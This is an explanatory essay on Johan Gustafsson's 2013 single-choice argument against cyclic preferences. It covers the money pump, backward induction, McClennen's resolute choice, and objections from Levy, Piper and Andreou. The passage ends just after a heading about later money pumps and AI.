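# Gustafsson's single-choice argument against cyclic preferences

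## Cyclic preferences, the money pump and two ways to escape it

A money pump is a set of trade offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Since the 1950s, philosophers and economists have used money pumps to argue that cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, are irrational. In "The Irrelevance of the Diachronic Money-Pump Argument for Acyclicity" (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2013), the philosopher Johan E. Gustafsson argues that the usual objections to this argument are irrelevant. He reasons that if the series of trades makes a good case against cyclic preferences, then so does a single choice among all three options, and the objections don't apply to that choice.

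In the title, Gustafsson calls the series of trades irrelevant ("diachronic" means extended over time) because one can make the case against cyclic preferences without it. He is not defending cyclic preferences, though the title is easy to misread that way. He also thinks that trades can support the case against them, and nine years later, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), he used new series of trades to argue for the same conclusion.

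### Cycles, acyclicity and transitivity

An agent strictly prefers X to Y when it ranks X at least as high as Y and does not rank Y at least as high as X. When it ranks each at least as high as the other, it is indifferent between them. From here on, "prefers" means strict preference, and X ≻ Y means that the agent prefers X to Y. Preferences are cyclic when the agent prefers each option on some list to the next one, and the last option to the first. Acyclicity requires that if X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ, then the agent does not prefer Xₙ to X₁.

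Transitivity is a stronger requirement. An agent who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, must also rank X at least as high as Z. Any cycle violates transitivity. In the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, the first two preferences require the agent to rank A at least as high as C, but C ≻ A means that the agent does not.

Transitivity can also fail without a cycle. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but who can tell one from three and prefers the sweeter cup. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent between one lump and two and between two and three, yet prefers three to one. This violates transitivity but is not a cycle, because she has only one strict preference. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic money pump covers only cycles and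 so falls short as a defence of transitivity in general. The pump would apply to the coffee drinker if she also preferred less sugar whenever she could not taste the difference. She would then prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

Cycles like this can arise without confusion. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz retells Schumm's example of three boxes of Christmas tree ornaments, each holding a red, a blue and a green ball. The shades differ slightly from box to box, often by too little for the buyer to notice. He prefers the first box to the second because its red is visibly nicer and he cannot tell their other balls apart. For the same kind of reason, he prefers the second to the third for its green, and the third to the first for its blue. Each preference looks sensible on its own, because one box seems better in one respect and no worse in any other. Anyone who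 claims that the preferences are irrational as a set therefore has to explain why.

### Mr. S and the department head

The best-known explanation began as an illustration. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, had proposed transitivity as a condition on rational preference, and they raised the following case as a difficulty for it. (They credit the inspiration to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation.) A cynical department head offers a certain Mr. S. a choice of three jobs:

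- A: a full professorship that pays $5,000
- B: an associate professorship that pays $5,500
- C: an assistant professorship that pays $6,000

Mr. S. prefers A to B, since the higher rank is worth more to him than $500. He prefers B to C for the same reason. But the salary gap between A and C is $1,000, which outweighs the difference in rank, so he prefers C to A.

The department head learns of these preferences. He starts with the assistant professorship, C, and offers Mr. S. the associate professorship, B, "for a small consideration". Mr. S. pays $25 for B, then another $25 for the full professorship, A. As Mr. S. is about to leave, the department head remembers that Mr. S. prefers C to A and tells him that this trade can be arranged too. Davidson and his co-authors end the story there, with Mr. S. having paid $50. If he accepts the third trade at the same price, he will have paid $75 to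 return to the assistant professorship. His preferences would then lead him to accept the same trades again, so long as the payments stay too small to change how he ranks the jobs.

Gustafsson traces the name "money pump" to a 1965 work by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips. Rabinowicz separates two steps in the argument that grew out of the example. The first is that someone can exploit an agent with cyclic preferences in this way. The second is that being exploitable in this way shows the preferences to be irrational. Rabinowicz has doubts about the second step, since an agent may have good reasons for each of its comparisons even if it loses money by acting on them. The two standard objections are to the first step.

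### One payment is enough

Later writers use a tidier version of the pump. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, observe that a single payment will do, and they begin the circle at A. Write A⁻ for A with a small certain loss and otherwise the same; Gustafsson calls this a souring of A. In Mr. S.'s case A⁻ could be the full professorship with $25 gone from his pocket. He faces up to three offers, and a refusal at any stage ends the matter:

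1. He holds A and may trade it for C. If he refuses, he keeps A.
2. If he accepted, he now holds C and may trade it for B. If he refuses, he keeps C.
3. If he accepted again, he now holds B and may trade it for A⁻. If he refuses, he keeps B.

His preferences are A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and he also prefers C to A⁻, as one would expect, since he prefers C even to A. If he treats each offer as the only one he will ever get, he accepts all three, because each gives him something he prefers to what he gives up. He ends with A⁻, though he could have kept A by refusing the first offer.

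Gustafsson also assumes that anyone who prefers A to B prefers it by some margin, so A could be made worse by some loss, perhaps a tiny one, and still be preferred to B. This rules out the reply that Mr. S. would never accept a loss to make a swap, in which case there would be no A⁻ that he prefers to B. The loss can be in anything the agent cares about. It need not be money, and giving money away would not be irrational for an agent who doesn't care about it.

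### Seeing the trades coming

So far Mr. S. has not known which trades he will be offered, and this weakens the argument, because a swindler who knows something his victim does not can take money even from perfectly rational people. To show that the fault lies in the preferences, the pump has to work on an agent who knows from the beginning which offers will come. Frederic Schick objected in "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986) that such an agent can easily stop the pump by turning down an offer once he sees where the trades are leading.

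In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy applies the objection to the 1955 story by having Mr. S. catch on after two exchanges and refuse the third. By then he holds A but would rather have C, even at the price of another $25, so refusing means acting against his own preference unless he expects more offers to follow. Accepting every trade leads to a loss, but that doesn't show that he should refuse the first one, because he could also stop partway.

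Backward induction is the standard way to settle the matter. The agent predicts what it would do at the last choice, uses that prediction to decide the choice before it, and so on back to the start. This reasoning applies to the one-payment pump as follows.

At the third offer, Mr. S. would choose between A⁻ and B, with no further offers to follow. He prefers A⁻, so he would accept.

At the second offer, he knows that if he traded C for B, he would go on to trade B for A⁻. His choice is therefore between A⁻, if he accepts, and C, if he refuses. He prefers C to A⁻, so he would refuse.

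At the first offer, accepting leads to C and refusing leaves him with A. Because he prefers C to A, he accepts. He then declines the next offer and ends up as an assistant professor, having paid nothing.

This result does not hang on his preferring C to A⁻. Suppose he had the odd combination of preferring C to A but A⁻ to C. Then he would accept the second offer as well as the third, so accepting the first would lead to A⁻. Since he prefers A to A⁻, he would refuse at once and keep A, again for free. Rabinowicz gives the general reason. An agent who reasons backwards and accepts the first trade has correctly predicted where it will end up, so it must prefer that outcome to what it started with. However many options the cycle contains, and however many rounds the exploiter has planned, the agent never finishes with something it likes less than its starting point, provided that a refusal ends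 the offers. (Later pumps, which arrange the offers differently, do catch agents who reason this way.)

The same reasoning also protects the Mr. S. of 1955, who pays at every exchange. He would accept the third offer if he got that far, so buying the full professorship would mean ending up as an assistant professor $75 poorer. He would rather remain an associate professor and be only $25 poorer, so he declines the second offer. Foreseeing this, he accepts the first. He has then paid $25 for a job he prefers to the one he had, which is an ordinary purchase.

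Critics object that backward induction requires the agent to trust that it will choose rationally later, even at points it could reach only by having already chosen irrationally. An agent that has chosen irrationally may have little reason to trust itself. This objection does not affect the argument in this short tree, because only the third offer comes after an irrational move, and at that point Mr. S. has no later choices to predict.

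Foresight does not change Mr. S.'s preferences. He keeps C and his money, but he still prefers B to C, and he turns B down only because he knows he would trade it away.

### Keeping to a plan

Edward McClennen offered a different escape in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He agreed that backward induction stops the standard pump, but he thought it a worse policy than what he called resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and keeping to it even when one would choose otherwise without the plan. As Rabinowicz explains it, a resolute agent considers all the outcomes it could reach, picks one worth choosing, and then makes each move that leads there. In the one-payment pump, Mr. S. can reach A, B, C and A⁻. He would hardly aim for A⁻ when he could have A, so he will not be pumped.

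Suppose Mr. S. plans to get B by accepting the first two trades and refusing the third. An agent who reasons backwards cannot get B, because he foresees that he would trade it away. A resolute Mr. S. can get it if he refuses the third offer, where someone with his original preferences would take A⁻. Gustafsson shows that planning for B is not enough, since an agent who reconsiders his options at the third offer may still accept it and lose money. According to McClennen, a person can stick to such a plan because committing to it changes his evaluations. Mr. S. prefers A⁻ to B before he starts, but once he has adopted the plan and begun to carry it out, he regards B as the one to choose.

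Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, argues that Schick's escape already depends on McClennen's, because noticing a pattern in one's past trades is no use without the resolve to break it. That seems right if Mr. S. notices the pattern late and has to refuse a final trade he would like to make. It is less convincing if he reasons backwards from the start, because he then prefers the outcome of each refusal he makes to the outcome of accepting, and needs no willpower to refuse.

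A resolute agent has to choose a final outcome from the whole set before the first trade, whereas an agent who uses backward induction only ever compares two outcomes at a time. If the resolute agent's preferences are cyclic, it is not obvious that he can make this choice, because for each of A, B and C there is another that he prefers. Rabinowicz calls a cycle "vicious" when it leaves the agent with no option worth choosing, and grants that a resolute agent would then have no plan to adopt. McClennen avoids the difficulty by assuming that every set of options contains at least one worth choosing. Gustafsson's 2013 argument starts from this choice among all three options, without the trades.

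## Gustafsson's 2013 argument from a single choice among three options

Suppose the department head gives up on trades. He lays all three contracts on his desk and tells Mr. S. to sign one of them, with no swaps afterwards. Gustafsson argues that this one choice is enough to show what is wrong with cyclic preferences. He calls the argument synchronic, because it involves only one moment of choice. It has four premises:

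1. It is irrational to choose an option when one prefers another available option to it.
2. Mr. S. could face a situation in which he has to choose one of A, B and C.
3. Whichever of the three he chooses, he prefers one of the others to it.
4. If some combination of preferences would force a person to choose irrationally in some possible situation, then that combination is itself irrational.

Premises 2 and 3 imply that there is a possible situation in which Mr. S. prefers another option to whichever one he picks. Any choice he makes there is irrational by premise 1, so his preferences are irrational by premise 4. The same reasoning works for a cycle of any length if the department head offers every option in the cycle at once, since for each option there is another that the agent prefers.

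### The four premises

Gustafsson calls premise 1 the non-dominated choice principle. He calls an option "dominated" when the agent prefers some other available option to it. (Decision theorists also use the word in a different sense, for an option that does worse than another however things turn out.) The principle is hard to dispute in ordinary cases. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, but takes the coffee when she could have either for free, seems to have made a mistake by her own standards. The principle wasn't new in 2013. Adrian Piper notes in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* that Davidson and his co-authors had already described a rational choice as one that selects a most-preferred option, or one of several tied for first place.

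The closely related Maximization Rule in Gustafsson's 2022 book permits an option if and only if the agent prefers no available option to it. The single-choice argument needs only the half of this rule that forbids an option when the agent prefers another available option to it.

That half is more open to dispute when every option is dominated. The book also discusses a more lenient rule, the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which it credits to Schwartz (1990). This rule forbids an option X only if the agent prefers some available Y both to X and to everything that X beats. Mr. S. prefers C to A, but A beats B and C does not, so the rule permits A. It permits B and C for the same reason. It still forbids A⁻, the full professorship minus $25, when A is available, because he prefers A both to A⁻ and to B, the only option that A⁻ beats.

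Anyone who adopts this rule rejects premise 1 and can say that Mr. S. may sign any of the three contracts. But they must also say that he may rationally sign A while preferring C, even though he could sign C instead at no cost.

Premise 2 requires only a possible situation. Walking out helps Mr. S. only if he would rather have no job than any of the three. If he ranks unemployment below them all, it is a fourth option, and he prefers each of the jobs to it. In any case, the example can specify that he has to sign something.

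Premise 3 follows from the cycle. If Mr. S. signs A, he prefers C; if he signs B, he prefers A; and if he signs C, he prefers B.

So far the criticism applies only to a choice, and premise 4 is needed to extend it to the preferences. In the 2022 book Gustafsson names this premise the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability. He defends it by arguing that there is no rational luck, meaning that whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on the situation she happens to be in. Suppose two candidates both have Mr. S.'s preferences. One applies to a department with two posts open and picks the one she prefers. The other applies to a department with all three open and cannot avoid a dominated choice. It would be strange to call the second candidate's preferences irrational and the first's rational when they differ only in which posts were open.

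Because the premise concerns possible situations, it doesn't matter how often anyone faces this choice. The book gives this answer to Richard Pettigrew's objection that an agent may think she is unlikely ever to meet an exploiter. Derek Parfit pointed out that cyclic preferences may also have good effects. The book replies similarly that the argument doesn't claim these preferences are bad for the people who have them.

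Premise 4 rules out the view, which some people may find attractive, that a person with fully rational preferences can still face a situation where every available choice is irrational. Someone who believes in such dilemmas could accept the first three premises and conclude only that the department head put Mr. S. in one, not that his preferences are irrational.

### Nothing to foresee and nothing to plan

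Schick argued that an agent can escape the money pump by seeing where the trades are leading, and McClennen argued that the agent can escape by adopting a plan and keeping to it. Neither approach helps in Gustafsson's case, because Mr. S. makes only one choice and so has no later choices to predict or plan. He also already knows everything about his situation.

Making a plan does not help Mr. S., because planning to sign B and then signing it amounts to signing B, and he prefers A. McClennen would reply that committing to the plan changes how Mr. S. evaluates the options. If that means he no longer prefers A to B, he has escaped the problem by giving up one of the preferences in the cycle. Critics of the money pump have likewise suggested that the victim could revise his preferences. In the book, Gustafsson replies that if the victim has to give up his cyclic preferences to be safe, the argument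 against them has succeeded.

An agent who reasons backwards through the trades has an excuse for ending up with C when he prefers B, since he would not have kept B. Mr. S., with all the contracts on the desk, has no such excuse, because he would keep B if he signed the contract for it.

### Why the money is only an illustration

In the single choice, the department head collects no bribes, and Mr. S. leaves with one of the three jobs at its full salary. If the argument works, losing money cannot be what makes cyclic preferences irrational. Mr. S.'s payments in the original story matter because they show that, whichever job he has, he would give up something he values to get a different one.

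Levy compares this with a remark by the philosopher David Lewis about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. Lewis observed that few swindlers offer such bets and that one can refuse to deal with those who do. He thought the bets matter because they reveal that a person holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, which is irrational even if the person never loses money.

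Gustafsson reads the 1955 story similarly. In a note in his 2022 book, he writes that it is not clear that Davidson and his co-authors meant to show that Mr. S. pays for something he could have kept for free. He thinks they meant only to illustrate that Mr. S. would regret any choice from the three jobs. Piper, who rejects the single-choice argument, agrees that the bribes are an illustration and that Mr. S. would be irrational even if he never paid one. In the same note, Gustafsson credits an earlier writer with the idea that this regret may itself be a sign of irrationality, even without trades. The economist Gordon Tullock had made a similar argument in 1964.

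### If the series of trades works, so does the single choice

The main thesis of the 2013 article is that if the sequential argument is cogent, so is the single-choice argument. This differs from the conclusion that cyclic preferences are irrational, since someone who rejects premise 1 can accept the thesis and think that both arguments fail. The thesis is also compatible with both arguments succeeding. It rules out only the view that the sequential argument is cogent and the single-choice argument is not.

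Gustafsson supports the conditional by asking what is supposed to be wrong with making the trades. Each trade looks fine on its own, so the fault must lie in the whole series, which leaves Mr. S. with A⁻ when he could have had A. In the article, Gustafsson takes the fault to be that Mr. S. has chosen against his own preference. In that case, he writes, in a passage that *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* quotes, "the sequential part of the argument is unnecessary", because the single choice makes Mr. S. do that directly.

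On this reading, the sequential argument requires premise 1 (applied to a whole series of choices), premise 4, and that Mr. S. accept the trades. The standard objections dispute only that he would accept them, which is why Gustafsson calls these objections irrelevant. They give no reason to doubt the single-choice argument.

The conditional is less secure if the trades are faulty specifically because Mr. S. gets nothing for his money. The sequential argument in the 2022 book rests on a narrower rule, the Principle of Unexploitability, under which it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free by refusing all offers. A person could accept this rule and reject premise 1. She might, for instance, follow the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which forbids A⁻ when A is available but allows A, B and C. She could then hold that a successful pump exposes a fault in Mr. S.'s preferences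 but that the choice at the desk does not.

Gustafsson writes in the book that giving an exploiter a free lunch seems worrying in a different way from merely ending up with less than another series of choices would have brought. So the conditional is convincing for the sequential argument as he understood it in 2013, but it doesn't obviously apply to his later version.

### Arrow's objection

The example describes only Mr. S.'s preferences between pairs of jobs. The economist Kenneth Arrow, in "Rational Choice Functions and Orderings" (1959), restricted preference to choices between two options. If preferences are nothing more than that, then knowing which job Mr. S. would take from each pair does not tell us which he would take from all three. Choosing A, B or C would be compatible with the example.

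Gustafsson replies, in a passage Levy quotes, that "we only need to know that he would choose something". The example can guarantee this by describing a situation in which he has to choose. It doesn't matter which job he takes, since premise 3 covers all three cases.

This is a good answer to the worry about predicting what Mr. S. will do. A critic can still ask whether his preferences between pairs are the right standard for judging a choice among three. Forcing him to choose something does not settle that question, and most of the published criticism of the argument focuses on it.

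### Endless sums and failures of transitivity without a cycle

As it stands, premise 1 is too strong. Suppose that someone can have any whole number of dollars by naming it, and that she always prefers more money to less. If she names a million, she could have had a million and one, which she prefers. The same is true of every number, so premise 1 rules out every choice she could make, and premise 4 then implies that it is irrational to prefer more money to less, which can't be right. In the 2022 book, Gustafsson raises a similar concern about infinite series of trades, where a rule against ever ending up with less than one could have had would count some clearly rational preferences as irrational.

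The remedy is to limit premise 1 to choices from a finite number of options. The argument then still applies to Mr. S., who has only three options, but not to anyone whose preferences are acyclic, because such a person can always find a non-dominated option in a finite set. She can start with any option, move to another if she prefers it, and repeat. Because her preferences are acyclic, she never returns to an option she has left, so with finitely many options she must eventually stop. She then prefers no other option to the one she has reached.

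The restriction is therefore principled. When the range of sums is endless, the difficulty comes from the options on offer and disappears once someone sets an upper limit. Mr. S.'s difficulty comes from how he ranks three jobs, so limiting the number of options would not remove it unless the limit excluded one of those jobs.

The same proof shows that the argument can count only against cyclic preferences. It therefore cannot establish transitivity, which rules out more than cycles. The coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump, and who cares only about taste, violates transitivity without having cyclic preferences. Offered all three cups, she can take the one with three lumps. She prefers neither of the others to it, so premise 1 does not count against her choice.

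Transitivity can also fail because a person cannot compare two options. She might prefer A to B and B to C but have no view about how A compares with C, which is different from being indifferent between them. Transitivity requires her to rank A at least as high as C, and she does not. But she can still choose A from all three without preferring either of the others to it.

Whether rationality permits such gaps also matters for the series of trades. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson (2016) discusses someone comparing careers in music, as a clarinettist, and law who is unwilling to judge either at least as preferred as the other. Her preferences may be incomplete, meaning that she ranks neither career at least as high as the other, or it may be indeterminate how she ranks them. Gustafsson argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences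 may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete, even if they may be indeterminate.

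## Objections to the single-choice argument

Most of the published criticism concerns premise 3, which states that whichever contract Mr. S. signs, he prefers another. This premise does more than restate his cycle, because the cycle consists of preferences between two jobs at a time, whereas he is now choosing among three. Other critics reject premise 1 or premise 4, granting that he must sign for a job he ranks below another but denying that this makes his preferences irrational.

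### From two options to three

Levy thinks that Gustafsson's answer to Arrow leaves a gap, because forcing Mr. S. to sign something doesn't settle what he prefers when all three jobs are available. Levy illustrates the gap with a case from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice is planning a holiday:

- Between Rome and the mountains, he prefers Rome, which seems the cultured choice.
- Between the mountains and home, he prefers the mountains, because staying at home would seem cowardly.
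- Between home and Rome, he prefers home.

Maurice's preferences among going to Rome, going mountaineering and staying at home form a cycle. Yet if he can choose among all three, he may happily go to Rome. He would rather stay at home if Rome were the only alternative, but staying at home would seem cowardly when he could also go mountaineering.

Levy's case shows that "prefers" is ambiguous in the argument. Premise 1 is plausible if it concerns what a person prefers in the choice she actually faces. The cycle guarantees premise 3 only if "prefers" means what she would prefer if the two options were the only ones. The argument works if these two kinds of preference always agree, but they differ in Maurice's case.

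To connect them, the argument needs a principle about how choices from large sets relate to choices from small ones. Levy suggests that property α, named by the economist Amartya Sen, would be enough. It says that an option someone chooses from a set is also one she chooses from any smaller set containing it. Suppose that Mr. S. obeys it, and that from any two jobs he takes only the one he prefers. Then he cannot choose from all three:

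- If he signs A, he must also take A when only A and C are available, but then he takes C.
- If he signs B, he must also take B when only A and B are available, but then he takes A.
- If he signs C, he must also take C when only B and C are available, but then he takes B.

Anyone who accepts property α as a requirement of rationality has a complete argument against cyclic preferences. But Maurice seems quite sensible, and he also violates property α, because he picks Rome from the three holiday options but home when only Rome and home are available. Levy concludes that we shouldn't build such a principle into the idea of preference.

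Levy also suggests that Mr. S. could choose at random. This doesn't seem to help unless Levy is already right that preferences between pairs don't carry over to the choice among all three contracts. If they do carry over and Mr. S. draws B, he still prefers A.

### When is it the same option?

The natural reply is that Maurice's preferences are not cyclic, because "home" stands for two different options. He prefers Rome to the mountains, the mountains to staying at home as a coward, and staying at home without cowardice to Rome. When he chooses among all three holidays, only the cowardly version of home is available, so choosing Rome no longer conflicts with property α.

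Levy answers, following Broome, that we cannot always divide an option in two according to what else was available. If we could, nobody could have cyclic preferences, and acyclicity would require nothing. So in some cases a person must treat C-rather-than-A and C-rather-than-B as equivalent, because they differ only in which option she turned down. Levy grants that someone with a cycle in such a case violates acyclicity, but he sees no reason why she must also treat C the same way when both A and B are available. On his view, she can prefer C to A when those are the only options and still choose A from all three without regret.

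In his 2022 book, Gustafsson proposes that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between having one for certain and having the other for certain. He applies this general rule to the holiday example. Staying at home when Rome is the only alternative differs from staying at home when mountaineering is the only alternative both in what the alternative is and in whether one is a coward. He thinks it is rational to care about the cowardice but not about the alternative as such. So staying at home when Rome is the only alternative is the same outcome as staying at home without being a coward.

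This matters because a cycle could otherwise be impossible to test. Suppose Maurice prefers mountaineering even to the outcome of staying at home when Rome is the only alternative. Nobody can offer him a choice between those two, because if mountaineering were available, Rome would not be the only alternative. But someone can offer him a choice between mountaineering and staying at home without cowardice.

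Under Broome's slightly different rule, outcomes are distinct if and only if rationality permits a preference between them. Gustafsson objects that two outcomes might be so different that rationality forbids both preferring one to the other and being indifferent between them. Broome's rule would then count them as the same outcome despite their differences.

One can extend Gustafsson's rule to Levy's answer. C, the assistant professorship at $6,000, has the same rank and salary whether Mr. S. is offered one other contract or two. If the extra contract changes nothing he may rationally care about, C is the same outcome in both cases, and his preference for C over A still holds when all three contracts are available. If it does change something, perhaps because passing up two higher ranks looks timid, the original description was incomplete, and his preferences may not be cyclic.

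Levy could reply that it is rational to care about the number of alternatives for its own sake. But he accepts that it isn't rational to care about which single alternative one turned down, and it is hard to see why the number should be different. Still, his objection shows that the single-choice argument depends on an assumption about what it is rational to care about, and this assumption isn't stated in the four premises.

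### Can a single choice go against a preference?

Adrian Piper raises a different objection to premise 3 in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*. She asks where Mr. S.'s ranking of the contracts comes from if he makes only one choice, since the contracts themselves don't supply one. According to the theory of revealed preference, which she takes Davidson and his co-authors to have accepted, people's choices reveal their preferences. If Mr. S. signs B, then B is what he most prefers. His choice can conflict with a preference only if he revealed that preference earlier, in which case the example covers more than one moment. Piper concludes that both cyclic preferences and money pumps require a series of choices.

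The conclusion follows if choice is the only evidence of preference and nothing else fixes what a person prefers. But on that view, nobody could violate premise 1 in a single choice, even with two options. Someone who had always preferred tea and absent-mindedly took the coffee would, at that moment, prefer coffee. Piper herself writes in a note that the difficulty of revealing two inconsistent preferences in one act is more than enough reason to reject the view. She still thinks Gustafsson needs to explain how Mr. S. could choose one job while preferring another that he had never chosen.

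Gustafsson gives such an account in his book, though in response to a different worry, about whether anyone could have preferences between all possible pairs of options. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options a certain way in one's mind if one compared them. He compares this to a calculator, which has a procedure for working out the sum of each pair of numbers instead of storing every sum. Similarly, Mr. S. can be disposed to rank A above B, B above C, and C above A at the same time, before he has chosen anything, even if the comparisons may take him a few moments. This seems to answer Piper, but it relies on a view of preference that some economists would not accept.

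### Does premise 1 beg the question?

A person with cyclic preferences who faces every option in the cycle must choose one that she ranks below another. Under Premise 1, every such choice is irrational. Defenders of cyclic preferences already know that these choices are unavoidable, so they have little reason to accept the premise. Chrisoula Andreou has argued that a case against cycles built on this premise therefore begs the question. In *Disorderly Preferences* (2023), she defends cyclic preferences and suggests that the money pump needs a different interpretation.

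Her main example is Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, which Budolfson (2024) describes in detail in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*. A person wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, and each step up passes more current through his body. He cannot confidently tell neighbouring settings apart by how they feel. He gets $10,000 for each step up, but he can never permanently go back. At every setting he prefers to go one step higher, but he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, where he would be rich and in excruciating pain.

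Andreou holds that all of these preferences can be rational. If the person could choose any setting at the start, Premise 1 would forbid all 1,001, including those that leave him comfortable and wealthy. In a passage Budolfson quotes, Andreou writes that rationality cannot demand that he avoid every dispreferred option, "since that is not possible". She says it instead demands that he not end up in an unnecessarily low category, for example with a terrible setting when great ones are available.

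Budolfson sets out a reply on behalf of standard choice theory, which denies that a rational person would have the cycle. Each extra $10,000 is worth less to someone who is already rich, while the extra pain matters as much as before. At some setting, the pain added by the next step must therefore outweigh the money, and a rational person would not prefer to take that step. But Budolfson also describes a case that favours Andreou. Someone starts at the best setting and gets one chance to go one step higher. Even if he knows that the step would leave him slightly worse off overall, the extra pain seems insignificant and the $10,000 does not, so it might seem rational to prefer the step. People who find this persuasive will not accept premise 1 as a reason to give up the cycle.

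The case of the person who takes coffee when she prefers tea gives premise 1 some independent support, but not enough to answer the charge of begging the question. She does seem to make a mistake, but she could have avoided it. Her case therefore supports equally well the weaker rule that one shouldn't take a dominated option when a non-dominated one is available. This rule doesn't apply to Mr. S. at the desk, because all his options are dominated. To get from the weaker rule to premise 1, one has to hold that a dominated choice is irrational even when every option is dominated, which is the point in dispute.

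Andreou starts from a principle that people on both sides can accept. If two options differ in only one respect, which the agent cares about, and the agent prefers the first in that respect, then it is irrational to make a choice, or a series of choices, that leads to the second. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, quotes this principle from Andreou's 2023 book.

Under this principle, Mr. S. must not end up with A⁻ when he could have had A, since the two differ only by $25. But A, B and C differ in both rank and salary, so the principle allows him to sign any of the three contracts. A defender of cyclic preferences can accept this principle without conceding anything, because Mr. S. gains nothing he cares about by paying for A.

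Thoma goes further and doubts that preferences between whole options are the right standard for judging choices. People usually begin with attitudes to particular features, such as rank and salary, and form an overall preference near the end of deliberating, which they can get wrong. If Mr. S. somehow preferred A⁻ to A, she would say that he had made a mistake and should take A anyway. This is a reason to doubt premise 1, since a person need not act on a mistaken preference. But it does less to defend cyclic preferences, because if one of Mr. S.'s three preferences misrepresents what he cares about, his preferences are faulty by his own standards, as Gustafsson maintains.

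### Dilemmas without a permissible choice

Andreou also points out that premise 4, the step from an irrational choice to irrational preferences, fails if a fully rational person can face a dilemma in which rationality forbids every option.

Someone who can have any whole number of dollars by naming it may seem to face a rational dilemma. Limiting premise 1 to choices among finitely many options avoids the conclusion that she is irrational, but someone who believes in rational dilemmas could instead leave the premise unlimited and say that she really does face one. The example alone isn't enough to show which response is right.

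One defence of premise 4 is that, in finite choices, only people with cyclic preferences ever violate premise 1 unavoidably. This suggests that the preferences are to blame. In his book, Gustafsson reasons similarly about two standards of rationality that conflict for some agents. Because the standards never conflict for agents whose preferences satisfy expected utility theory, he takes the conflict as evidence against the preferences rather than the standards.

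Rejecting premise 4 doesn't threaten Gustafsson's conditional thesis that the single-choice argument is cogent if the sequential one is. His money-pump arguments use the same premise to infer a fault in the agent's preferences from what the agent is forced to do. If dilemmas are possible, both the sequential and single-choice arguments fail.

### Can the trades succeed where the single choice fails?

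The conditional thesis is in more trouble if someone replaces premise 1 with the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which forbids an option only when the agent prefers some other option both to it and to everything it beats. Suppose that Mr. S. can choose among A, A⁻, B and C, with C preferred to A⁻ as well as to A:

| Option | Mr. S. prefers these to it | He prefers it to these | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | A⁻, B | Permitted, because he does not prefer C to B |
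| B | A, A⁻ | C | Permitted, because he prefers neither A nor A⁻ to C |
| C | B | A, A⁻ | Permitted, because he does not prefer B to A or A⁻ |
| A⁻ | A, C | B | Forbidden, because he prefers A to B as well as to A⁻ |

So the rule excludes only A⁻. Not every substitute for premise 1 does this. Thoma and Gustafsson both mention an older rule of Schwartz's, which permits every member of a smallest group such that the agent prefers nothing outside the group to anything in it. If such a group contains A, it must also contain C, which he prefers to A, B, which he prefers to C, and A⁻, which he prefers to B. The older rule therefore permits A⁻ too.

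The Principle of Unexploitability also forbids Mr. S. from knowingly paying for A when he could have kept it by refusing every offer. But when he chooses among A, B and C, the principle allows any of the three, because none is a worse version of a contract he could have kept. If the department head also puts A⁻ on the desk, Mr. S. can obey the principle by signing one of the other three.

A single choice never forces Mr. S. to violate the Principle of Unexploitability, so premise 4 gives no reason to condemn his preferences. A series of trades might force him to violate it, because each offer is a choice between two outcomes, and the Uncovered-Choice Rule always requires him to choose the one he prefers of the two. In the one-payment pump, for example, the rule forbids A⁻ while A is still available. But by the third offer only A⁻ and B remain, so the rule requires him to take A⁻. An agent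 with foresight can avoid reaching that point, but Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump works against such agents too.

Someone can therefore consistently accept the argument from the trades and reject the one from the single choice. No source cited here draws this conclusion, but it follows from the rules they discuss, and it contradicts the conditional thesis if that thesis covers pumps of this kind. Someone who holds this position also doesn't have to treat choices between two options as a special case. Thoma explains the idea behind the Uncovered-Choice Rule as a double test, on which the rejected option loses directly to another option and does no better than that option against any third. When there are only two options, there is no third, so losing directly is enough.

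Levy's objection, too, would count against the single-choice argument but not the money pump, although he thinks both fail. Each trade in the pump involves only two outcomes, so the pump can work with pairwise preferences and doesn't need property α.

Thoma suggests applying the Uncovered-Choice Rule instead to the result of the whole series, so that Mr. S. must not end up with A⁻ if he could have had A. At the third offer he would then have to keep B, even though he prefers A⁻. She finds this no stranger than letting him sign A when he prefers C, which the rule already does. If she is right, he can keep his cyclic preferences without losing money, and neither argument succeeds.

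Gustafsson rejects this kind of solution. A is no longer available by the third offer, and he sees no reason for Mr. S. to choose between the remaining options on the basis of a lost opportunity. He holds that choosing against one's preference at the moment of choice is irrational, and adds in a note that this at least seems right when the number of options is finite. If that claim applies to three contracts as well as to two, it amounts to premise 1, and the person who accepts only the trades has chosen irrationally at the desk. But in the book he uses the claim against people who stick to plans, and doesn't base his argument for acyclicity on a single choice. He says only that the regret Mr. S. would feel whichever contract he signed "may be a sign of irrationality".

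## Gustafsson's later money pumps and arguments about AI

In 2013, Gustafsson avoided the foresight objection by giving Mr. S. only one choice, which leaves him nothing to foresee. Gustafsson later answered the objection directly, with a series of offers that exploits an agent who knows every offer in advance and uses backward induction.

### An exploiter who repeats his offers

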